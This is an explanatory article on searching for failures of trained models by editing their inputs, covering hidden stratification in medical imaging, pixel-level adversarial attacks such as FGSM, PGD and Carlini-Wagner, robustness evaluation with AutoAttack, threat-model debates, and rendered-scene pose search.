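# Finding the failures of learned systems by searching over edits to their inputs

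## What it means to search for a model's failures

In failure search, a person or a program tests a trained model, called the model under test, by changing its inputs and looking for failures. A failure is an input on which the model's output is wrong. The model may be a classifier that names the animal in a photograph, a detector that finds pedestrians for a car, or a language model that answers questions. Security researchers call these searches adversarial attacks, software engineers call them test generation, and engineers of aircraft and driving systems call them falsification.

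Most developers test a model more simply. They run it on a fixed test set of labelled examples, held out for this purpose, and report its accuracy, the share it gets right. The share it gets wrong is its failure rate. Both numbers are averages over every kind of input in the test set, weighted by how common each kind is. A kind that makes up 4% of the test set can therefore add at most four percentage points to the failure rate, even if the model gets every instance wrong.

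### What an average leaves out

The effect can be large enough to reverse a choice between models. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, asked five models that take an image and a question and answer in text 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The most accurate model overall, MedGemma, was right 69.8% of the time but found only 38% of the 432 cases of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Lingshu was right 62.0% of the time but found 67% of the same cases. Two other models found none of them, and gave fluent, anatomically detailed reasons for answering no.

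Failures can also be concentrated in some cases of a single diagnosis. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) evaluates a chest X-ray classifier by its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87. When a radiologist split the positive images by whether they showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition, the AUC was 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without one. Since 80% of the positive test images had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected performance on patients who had already been treated.

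A fixed test set has a further weakness, which is that it usually comes from the same places as the training data. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, trained an animal classifier on photographs from ten automatic wildlife cameras. On other days at those same cameras it was wrong on 19.06% of images. At camera sites absent from the training data it was wrong on 41.04%. Their paper also opens with what became the field's stock example, three photographs of cows run through a commercial recognition service. The service labelled the cow in an alpine pasture correctly with 99% confidence, and for a cow on a beach its top five labels included water, beach and seashore but no cow. (Three photographs are an illustration. The camera figures are the measurement.)

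Developers can break an average down by age, sex or hospital, but only where those details were recorded. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures that depend on image characteristics missing from the clinical records. Hand-built benchmarks are also limited because, according to *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), they take a lot of labour and cover only what their designers think of. Failure search tries to get around both limits by making the inputs that the collection lacks.

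### The general form of a search

The methods differ a great deal in detail, but nearly all of them fit one formula:

choose e in E to maximise L(f(e(x)), y), subject to o(e(x)) = y

- x is the starting input, for example a photograph of a cow in a pasture, and y is its correct label, "cow".
- f is the model under test. It takes an input and returns an output, typically a probability for each possible label.
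- E is the edit space, the set of changes the search may make, and e is one edit from that set. The edited input is e(x).
- L is the loss, the score that the search tries to raise. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to y.
- o is the oracle, the source of correct answers. In practice it is a person, or some stand-in for a person's judgement.

Suppose E contains only four backgrounds for the cow, and the model gives "cow" a probability of 0.97 in the pasture, 0.91 in a barn, 0.62 on snow and 0.08 on a beach. The losses are 0.03, 0.09, 0.48 and 2.53, so the search returns the beach. A program can try all four edits, but it cannot try every possible shift in pixel values, because a colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 separate numbers. There are soon too many nameable edits to try as well, since six attributes with ten settings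 each already give a million combinations.

A higher loss does not always mean a wrong answer. Suppose the correct label is "cow". If a model gives "cow" a probability of 0.40 and every other label less, its answer is correct and its loss is 0.92. If it gives "cow" 0.45 and "horse" 0.50, its answer is wrong, but its loss is lower, at 0.80. So a search looks for edits that raise the loss, then checks separately whether the output is wrong.

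The constraint is the main difficulty in this literature, because no program can compute o exactly. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) describes the two main ways of handling this. The older way allows only edits that keep the image within a small distance ε of a labelled original that the model classifies correctly, and assumes that such small edits don't change the true label. The paper's own definition drops the distance limit and counts any image in the oracle's domain for which o(x) ≠ f(x). This allows far more inputs, including some generated from random noise without an original photograph, but the label can no longer be safely assumed. Song and colleagues therefore asked an image generator for a given class and paid people to check that the result belonged to it.

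What a successful search proves also depends on the question it was meant to answer. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks for systems such as cars and aircraft: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues) teaches both falsification, which means finding failures, and probability estimation in a common framework. The formula above addresses only the first task. If one edit in 10,000 makes the model fail, a good search will find it, but the researcher won't know whether such failures are rare or common. The other two tasks require a probability for each edit, based on how often snow, beaches or odd camera angles occur in use.

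A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. Corso and colleagues note that confidence grows with the number of samples, but sampling may never cover the whole search space. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists in small networks, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for it.

### Gradient search and output-only search

The simplest search tries edits at random. This becomes impractical when failures are rare, since a failure that occurs once in 100,000 edits takes 100,000 tries on average to find. Better searches use the score to decide what to try next, and they differ in how much of the model the searcher can see.

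Gradient search needs access to the model's internals, so it is called a white-box method. The gradient is a list of derivatives, one for each adjustable number in the edit, that give the rate at which the loss would rise if that number increased slightly. The program computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network, moves every number a little in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. Without the gradient, a program would need at least one query for each of the 150,528 pixel values above to get the same information. Every step from edit to loss must be smooth, so gradient search can be used to change brightness but not to swap one word for another or a van for a bus.

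In output-only search, or black-box search, the searcher submits inputs and sees only the model's outputs. A typical version keeps a population of candidate edits, scores each one, discards the poor ones, and combines or randomly alters the rest. This method works with any edit, smooth or not, and with commercial models available only through a public interface. A searcher without access to a model's internals can also run a gradient search on a surrogate model and hope that the failures it finds transfer, meaning that they also occur in the model under test.

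*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) compares a gradient search with a population search called Mimicry. Against one classifier of everyday photographs, the gradient search needed about 25 model evaluations per test image and Mimicry about 2,500. Their running times were much closer, at 94 seconds for the gradient search and 109 for Mimicry, because each gradient step had to run backwards through a large image generator. On a face dataset the gradient search was slower, at 221 seconds against 52, although Mimicry hardly ever produced a failure there. The number of evaluations alone is therefore a poor guide to running time. The two methods also used different generators, so these figures do not isolate how much the gradient itself helps.

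### Validity, label preservation, realism and interpretability

A wrong output on an edited input may mean several things, and authors have often treated them as the same. In the earlier example of the cow in the pasture, a classifier that chooses among ten farm animals gets the original right, but four different edits each make the search program record a failure.

In edit one, thick fog covers the animal completely. Fog does occur in real photographs, and anyone can say what went wrong, but the image is invalid because nobody can tell which animal it shows. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human can confidently assign it a label from the task's own set. Ordinary software can reject a bad input, as a square-root function does when it raises an error on a negative number, but an animal classifier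 given a picture of a car still returns an animal. Invalid inputs therefore get counted as failures without anyone noticing, and Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025), in *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, warn that they can make test results misleading.

Another edit reshapes the cow until it is plainly a horse. The picture is valid and looks like a photograph. The model correctly classifies it as a horse, but the program counts an error because it still uses the label "cow". The edit violated label preservation, the assumption that the correct answer stays the same when the image changes. Riccio and Tonella found this assumption built into the test generators they studied, and crowd studies of generated images have since measured how often it fails.

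If a picture of a cow is edited so that the cow has purple and green checks, people still see a cow, so a model that answers "sheep" has made a genuine error. But the image is unrealistic, because it does not resemble what the classifier would encounter on a farm. Researchers disagree about whether such cases count. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) accepts any image with a recognisable class, realistic or not. Song and colleagues confine the oracle's domain to images that look realistic to people, and Weissl and colleagues doubt that a cartoon-like picture is a valid test. The answer should depend on the purpose of the test. Unrealistic images matter to someone defending a road-sign reader against sabotage, because a saboteur can make a strange sign, but they are of little use for estimating next month's errors.

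The last edit shifts scattered pixel values so slightly that the photograph looks unchanged. The picture is still realistic and its label is still correct, but the model classifies it as "sheep" and no viewer can explain why. This failure is not interpretable. A set of failures is interpretable if a person can correctly say in words what they have in common. If an edit adds snow and also dulls the contrast, a viewer will naturally blame the snow, and will be wrong if the model handles other snowy cows well. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people to describe groups of misclassified images, then tested the descriptions on new images. The number of images that fitted a description had no significant association with whether the description was correct.

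### Failure groups

One failing image gives a developer little to act on. A failure group is a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model errs more often than usual. Many papers call this a slice, and *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "error slice".

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 animal photographs and the model gets 80 of them wrong, a failure rate of 8%. Sorting the photographs by animal and place gives these invented counts:

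| | On a beach | Elsewhere | All places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows | 24 wrong of 40 (60%) | 10 of 160 (6.3%) | 34 of 200 (17%) |
| Other animals | 6 of 60 (10%) | 40 of 740 (5.4%) | 46 of 800 (5.8%) |
| All animals | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |

Cows on beaches make up 4% of the images and 30% of the errors. Johnson and colleagues measure such a group by its gap, the accuracy on all the images minus the accuracy on the group, which here is 92% minus 40%, or 52 points. They take the images of one class as the baseline, and against all cows the gap is 83% minus 40%, or 43 points. Both gaps exceed 20 points, which they give as an example of a gap large enough to count. Fixing all 24 errors in the group would lower the overall failure rate only from 8% to 5.6%, so the average alone would not reveal the group.

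The table also shows that the description needs both of its parts. The model makes few errors on cows elsewhere or on other animals on beaches. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a rule for tags, the words that a separate program attaches to each image. Within one class, a set of tags marks a failure group if accuracy falls by a chosen amount on images that carry all the tags, if there are enough of these images, and if dropping any one tag clearly raises accuracy (by at least 10 points for a set of two tags). One classifier in the paper was right on 81.96% of fox images, on 47.83% of those with foxes in dry grass, and on 35.29% of those in a zoo with a white object in view.

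The size requirement guards against chance results, since three errors in four images are weak evidence. Chance results also become more likely as more groups are examined. Rezaei and colleagues used about 100 tags per class, which gives roughly four million combinations of up to four tags, and some of these will have high error rates by chance. A group's failure is credible once the model also fails on new images that fit the group's description. Rezaei and colleagues ran this test.

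### The kinds of evidence

Researchers have searched for failures in five kinds of input. Optimised pixels can show that a failure lies very close to an input the model handles correctly. Rendered scenes can tie a failure to an exact pose, position or lighting, to the extent that the simulator resembles the world. Generated edits can change one nameable thing in a realistic image and, if nothing else changes, show whether the model's answer depends on it. Collected images show that failures occur on inputs a camera recorded, and how often they occur in that collection. Edited text can show whether a language model's answer depends on wording when the meaning stays the same.

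Three further kinds of study test the findings themselves. Human checks measure how many reported failures still have a label that people agree on. Planted-fault studies test whether a search method can find a weakness that researchers deliberately built into a model. Repair trials test whether training on the failures found lowers the failure rate on new inputs of the same kind, and how it affects the model's accuracy elsewhere.

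## Searching over pixels with adversarial examples

By 2004, spammers were getting past learned filters by adding harmless words to their messages. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that changes too small to see often change an image classifier's answer. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a nearly identical image that the network got wrong, which they called an adversarial example. Researchers had expected a good classifier to give the same answer after such a small change.

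They set up the search as a minimisation. Take an image x whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, pick a wrong label l, and find the smallest change r that produces it:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The predicted label changes abruptly, so the condition f(x + r) = l has no useful gradient. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised c‖r‖ plus a loss that falls as the model gives l a higher probability, and adjusted the weight c until the label changed.

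In one demonstration, small changes to the pixels made AlexNet, a well-known image classifier of the time, label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Random noise does far less damage than changes found by the search. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable, yet 51% were still labeled correctly. Changes found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced accuracy to zero.

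Adversarial examples also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues tested the examples found on each of six digit classifiers on the other five. The share misclassified ranged from 2% to 87%, and exceeded half in only three of the thirty pairings. Some examples were misclassified even by networks trained on entirely different images, so the failures could not all be accidents of one training run.

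### The linear explanation and the fast gradient sign step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are vulnerable to these examples because they are too linear. Researchers had first guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme non-linearity.

Their argument starts with a model that multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results to get a score. If each value changes by ηᵢ, the score changes by the sum of wᵢηᵢ. Suppose no value may move by more than ε. The largest possible increase then comes from moving every value by the full ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The score rises by

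ε × m × n

where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign.

A colour image 224 pixels square has 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 values. If the average weight is 0.01 and each value moves by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the log-odds of "cow", a drop of that size takes the model from 95% confident to 5%. With the same weights and step, the score for an image of 784 values would shift by only 0.03, so the effect depends on the number of inputs.

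The size of the shift also depends on the signs of the pixel changes. If every weight has size 0.01 and each pixel value moves up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel and the typical shift is about 0.015, nearly 400 times smaller than when every change matches the sign of its weight. Random noise is therefore a poor way to look for these failures.

A deep network is not a weighted sum, but over a short distance its loss behaves roughly like one:

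L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢηᵢ

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value i. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the best change under the same limit:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Its edit space is the set of images in which no value differs from the original by more than ε, a maximum-norm bound written ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. The method needs one backward pass through the network. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a network misclassify 87% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They set ε to 0.1, and the values in the preprocessed images had a standard deviation of about 0.5. On average, the network gave its wrong answers a probability of 97%.

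They took the success of such a crude step as evidence for the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the explanation more directly. Many networks are made of linear pieces joined at creases, and the paper checks whether an image and its FGSM counterpart lie on the same piece. They do not, and there are more creases in the FGSM direction than in a random one. That rules out the strict version of the explanation. A looser version may survive, because the network's output can still change almost linearly across many creases if the slope changes little at each. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) had found that the raw score of the wrong class rose almost linearly on the way from an image to its adversarial counterpart, with a correlation above 0.9.

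### Projected gradient descent

One big step relies on the gradient at the starting image, and the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL) )

where α is the size of a step and Π, the projection, returns the image to the edit space whenever a step has carried it outside. Under a maximum-norm bound the projection is simple. Suppose ε is 8/255, α is 2/255, and one pixel value rises at every step. After four steps it has reached the limit. A fifth step would take it to 10/255 above the original, so the program sets it back to 8/255, and it also keeps every value between black and white.

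The loss surface has many peaks, and a search that climbs from one point could get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the runs ended in quite different places but at very similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no method using only gradients would do much better than PGD, and that a network able to withstand PGD would withstand those other methods too. Their own networks, which they trained on the failures PGD found, have held up fairly well since. PGD turned out to be less reliable as a general test of other people's networks.

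### The Carlini and Wagner objective

By 2016 several groups had published training methods or network designs meant to remove adversarial examples. One of the most promising was defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the softened output probabilities of a first. It had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks.

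Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · max( max{Zᵢ : i ≠ t} − Zₜ , −κ )

Z stands for the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities in its last step. The second term is the highest other logit minus the target's. If the logits are 9 for cow, 6 for horse and 2 for sheep, and the target is horse, the gap is 3. It reaches zero when the horse logit equals the cow logit. If κ is zero, the term cannot fall any further, so from then on the search only shrinks δ. A larger κ leads to more confident wrong answers. Carlini and Wagner found such high-confidence failures on an ordinary network and used them to break the distilled one by transfer. They measured δ by Euclidean length, by the largest change to any value, and by the number of pixels changed, and they chose c by binary search.

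Much of the improvement came from using logits in place of probabilities. When a network gives one answer a probability close to 1, small changes to the image hardly move the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of a probability, was about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c suits both places. On handwritten digits with randomly chosen targets, the cross-entropy version needed changes about 25% larger than the logit version.

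### How weak attacks made defences look strong

Every attack gives an upper bound on robustness. If a model classifies 870 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack finds failures near 400 of those, the model's accuracy under attack is at most 47%. A better attack may find another 30 failures and lower the figure to 44%, but no attack can raise it. A researcher who tests a new defence with a weak attack therefore gets an accuracy figure that is too high, and has little incentive to look for a better attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 published defences that three follow-up papers had shown to be weaker than reported.

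A common cause is gradient masking, in which a defence leaves the failures in place but makes the gradient useless for finding them. This can happen by accident. For example, multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its answers, but it turns logits of 9, 6 and 2 into 9,000, 6,000 and 2,000. The probability of "cow" goes from 0.95 to a number that the computer rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published defence whose gradient entries were nearly all zero. Dividing its logits by a constant made PGD work again.

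Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss. This is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, and at set checkpoints it halves them and returns to the best image so far if progress has stalled.
- APGD with a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form this divides the gap between the correct class and its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, with a minus sign in front. For logits of 9, 6 and 2 it is −3/7, and multiplying every logit by 1,000 leaves it at −3/7.
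- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that causes an error.
- Square Attack, an output-only method that tries random changes and keeps those that help. Masked gradients don't affect it.

An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran the set on 49 models from recent papers, leaving aside those with random components. Accuracy under attack came out below the published figure for 48 of them, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its authors had used a far more expensive version of PGD with 180 restarts. Four of the models show why variety matters. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

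| Model | No attack | Published figure under attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Defence A, CIFAR-10 | 93.52 | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Defence B, CIFAR-10 | 79.28 | 52.40 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Defence C, handwritten digits | 98.86 | 64.25 | 30.50 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

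Someone testing defence A with only the cross-entropy attack would have reported 89% accuracy for a model whose true worst-case accuracy is zero. On defence B, FAB found no adversarial examples, while random search, which uses no gradients, did better than the other three attacks.

Croce and Hein present AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks, as a minimum test, and no fixed set can be more than that. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against a particular defence after studying how it works. Existing attacks have been tuned on existing defences, so their failure against a new defence is weak evidence that it is robust.

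### What the norm bound secures and what it costs

All of the searches above keep the edited image close to the original, which largely solves the oracle problem. If no pixel value can change by more than 8/255, about 3% of the range from black to white, the search cannot remove the cow, reshape it into a horse or hide it in fog. Researchers can therefore reuse the original label for thousands of edited images without anyone checking them, which hardly any other edit space allows.

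The guarantee does not hold if the original photograph was mislabelled or ambiguous, because the edited one will be too. The bound also has to be small enough for the task, and *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) recommends the largest ε that still preserves the class, which leaves little margin. The choice of norm matters too, since a limit on the number of changed pixels would allow the short stroke that turns a handwritten 1 into a 7. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a set of images at the same Euclidean distance from one original, and some look almost the same as it while others are badly damaged.

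The bound also excludes many harmless changes. If a photograph of a black-and-white fence shifts sideways by one pixel, nobody will notice, but values along every edge jump from 0 to 1, more than thirty times the limit of 8/255. Snow, dusk or a new camera angle changes the image much more. The search covers only a tiny region around each test image, and most inputs a system will receive in use lie outside it.

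Inside that region, failures are unlikely to turn up by chance. In the worked example, the shift of 5.9 requires all 150,528 values to move in the directions given by the signs of their weights, and random noise almost never does that. The noise a camera adds to every photograph is not chosen using a gradient, as PGD's changes are, so a high success rate for PGD is almost no evidence of a model's failure rate in use.

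People also cannot describe these perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a very simple classifier, a logistic regression that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after an FGSM step with ε at 0.25. For this model, the most damaging change is known exactly, because it is given by the sign of each weight. Printed as an image, that change has no recognisable connection with 3s or 7s.

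### Predictive features or accidents of one network

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these failures still reveal something about what a model has learned. In their account, photographs contain faint patterns that people don't use but that correlate with the labels. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns these patterns along with features people do use, such as ears and tails. An attack can then fool the classifier by changing the faint patterns while leaving the ears and tails intact.

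"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function that assigns a number to each image. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, meaning it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image. A useful but non-robust feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but small changes to those images can make it predict the wrong label.

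The paper's best-known experiment tests whether such features exist in real data. Ilyas and colleagues assigned each class a different target class. If the target for cats was "dog", for example, they searched for a small change to each training image of a cat that made a standard classifier classify it as a dog, then put the changed image in a new training set with that label. They did the same for all the other classes, so to a person, every label in the new set is wrong. They then trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

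A network that had learned from the visible animals would call every test cat a dog and score close to zero, and guessing would score 10% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The network scored 43.7%. When the new labels were assigned at random instead, it scored 63.3%, compared with 95.3% for normal training. On a simplified version of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the scores were 64.4% with the original relabeling and 87.9% with random labels. The small changes were the only thing in the new set that linked images to labels in a way that could help on the test images, so they must have carried information that also holds for real dogs.

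The fixed version provides stronger evidence than the random one, despite its lower score. In the random version, a little of the visible content can leak into the new labels, as a later commentary on the experiment measured. With the fixed rule, the visible content points the model away from the right answer.

This may also explain why failures transfer between networks, since different networks trained on similar photographs learn the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images and found that the original failures transferred most often to the designs that learned best from those images.

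The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that some adversarial examples exploit predictive features, but their title implies that all do. They acknowledge in a footnote that some may not, and another researcher had already built adversarial examples that don't transfer and from which a new network learns nothing useful. To measure how common each kind is, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the relabelling experiment with the same outcome, then trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an edit changes the copies' average output about as much as swapping one class for another would, it has probably altered a feature that all of them learned from the data. If their output barely changes, the failure is specific to one network, and Crawford and colleagues call it an adversarial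 bug.

With very small ε, a sizeable share of the failures were bugs, but above a certain ε most involved shared features. The two kinds also respond differently to a random flip, crop, slight rotation or colour shift. After such a change, 95% of ordinary PGD failures kept the wrong label, while 86% of the failures built not to transfer went back to the right one. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two extremes. A failure found with a tiny ε may therefore not carry over to the next training run of the same model, which a tester can easily check by trying it on a few retrained copies.

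### Whether small-norm attacks match a real threat

A separate dispute is about security, the stated motivation for many of the defence papers. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers used the same one, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm bound. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would be limited to undetectable changes, and found no convincing example.

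The usual example was a stop sign altered to deceive a self-driving car. But an attacker can reliably get the same result by putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs down, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing do need to get past an automatic copyright filter, but their viewers will tolerate cropped or re-filmed video. Spammers create their images from scratch. In each case the attacker has far more freedom than the norm bound allows, so a defence that holds only within the bound protects against very little.

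Carlini and colleagues concede that the norm-bounded threat model is highly limited and that robustness within it does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly also fail when the attacker may make larger ones. This must be true if the attacker controls the pixels, because the larger set of allowed edits contains the smaller one. It is less certain if the attacker can only paint on a road sign, and so cannot set each value the camera records. Lacking that control does not always prevent an attack, since Carlini and Wagner cite work in which adversarial images still caused errors after being printed and photographed.

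Their other argument for worst-case search applies even without an attacker. If a system fails once in a billion inputs, a million random trials have only a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, while a strong enough search can find it. Because the norm, ε and the test images are fixed, two laboratories can also attack the same model and compare their results. If one attack reduces accuracy to 44%, that is the lowest known upper bound until another attack lowers it. Public rankings such as RobustBench depend on results being comparable in this way. Tests that add snow or new backgrounds have no agreed limit on how much the image may change.

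The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers. Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are good reasons outside security to study small changes, and Carlini and colleagues want every defence paper to state its threat model. They differ mainly in emphasis. Gilmer and colleagues have the better case on practical security, because they identify attackers who exist and the norm-bounded papers mostly do not. The bound is most useful for comparing models under a condition that everyone can reproduce.

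### Vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, and the 2026 results in Crawford and colleagues are for such classifiers, trained on small images. Vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in text, also receive the image as pixel values, so anyone with a model's weights can run PGD on it. That does not establish how often the attack succeeds on current models.

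Recent stress tests of these models have used other kinds of change. *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale, 2026) uses new images that differ visibly from the originals but have the same correct answer, a middle ground between invisible pixel changes and wholesale changes of dataset. Accuracy on questions about images fell by about 23% across the vision-language models tested. This is good evidence that current models still fail on edited images, but it doesn't show whether they are still as sensitive to a shift of 1/255 as the classifiers of 2013 were.

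## Searching over rendered and simulated scenes

A renderer is a program that draws an image from a description of a scene: the objects, their positions and angles, the lights and the camera. A tester can search over that description instead of over pixels. Turning a bus by 30 degrees changes only one number in the description, but it changes almost every pixel of the bus, far more than a norm bound would allow. The tester still knows the correct label because the bus is the only object in the scene, although the image can be invalid if the camera is so close that yellow paint fills the frame. The tester also knows the settings that produced each failure, such as a pitch of 40 degrees and a distance of 12 metres, so another tester can reproduce it and then change one setting at a time to see which ones matter.

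### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched over pose alone. They bought about 100 three-dimensional models and kept the 30 most realistic, 20 of them vehicles. They mainly tested Inception-v3, a Google classifier that gets 77.45% of ImageNet photographs right. It was right 83.23% of the time on 36 ordinary views of each object, so it could recognise the renders. They then drew poses at random, using three numbers for position and three for rotation: yaw (turning left or right), pitch (tipping forwards or back) and roll (tipping sideways). For the median object, the classifier was right on only 3.09% of poses.

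Random sampling gives an upside-down bus the same weight as an upright one, so that figure does not measure how often the classifier fails in use. Alcorn and colleagues themselves call classifying an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. Their test of small changes is more worrying. They started from poses the classifier got right and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw, and a tilt of 8 degrees rarely makes a fire engine hard for a person to recognise.

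With so few numbers to adjust, a searcher can estimate a gradient from outputs alone. The program moves each number slightly up and slightly down, renders both versions and compares the losses. Alcorn and colleagues used nine numbers, including two for each angle, so each gradient estimate took 18 renders. When they tried to produce a particular wrong label, this search succeeded in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

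The classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 also failed on poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified, with median failure rates of 99.9% and 99.4%. The AlexNet figure is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses anyway. The result for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different set of photographs, is more informative. Across 13 objects that it recognised well in ordinary views, YOLOv3 was right on 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and 24.50% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified.

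Training AlexNet on the failing poses cut its error on the same 30 objects to 6.7%. It was still wrong 89.2% of the time on seven new objects from the same classes, so most of what it learned applied only to the original 30 objects.

### A general tool for turning the dials

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to many kinds of edit at once. The user supplies 3D objects and backgrounds and chooses "controls", such as pose, zoom, background, surface texture or camera effects. A search policy, for example trying every point on a grid, determines which combinations of settings to render. The program runs the model being tested on each image and records the result with the image's settings. Leclerc and colleagues used 3DB to test a ResNet-18 classifier, which gets 69.8% of ImageNet photographs right, on 3D models of 16 kinds of object.

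Leclerc and colleagues placed a coffee mug in 408 backgrounds. The classifier did best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, where mugs are common. Accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose, so clutter probably mattered more than an unfamiliar place, unlike in the example of the cow on the beach. Other failures appeared only when two settings were combined. For example, the classifier was generally accurate on an orange at double zoom, but not at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene. Texture had the largest effect. When the researchers covered eight objects in seven animal skins, accuracy on images the classifier had previously got right fell by 90–95%, and its answers usually matched the skin better than the shape.

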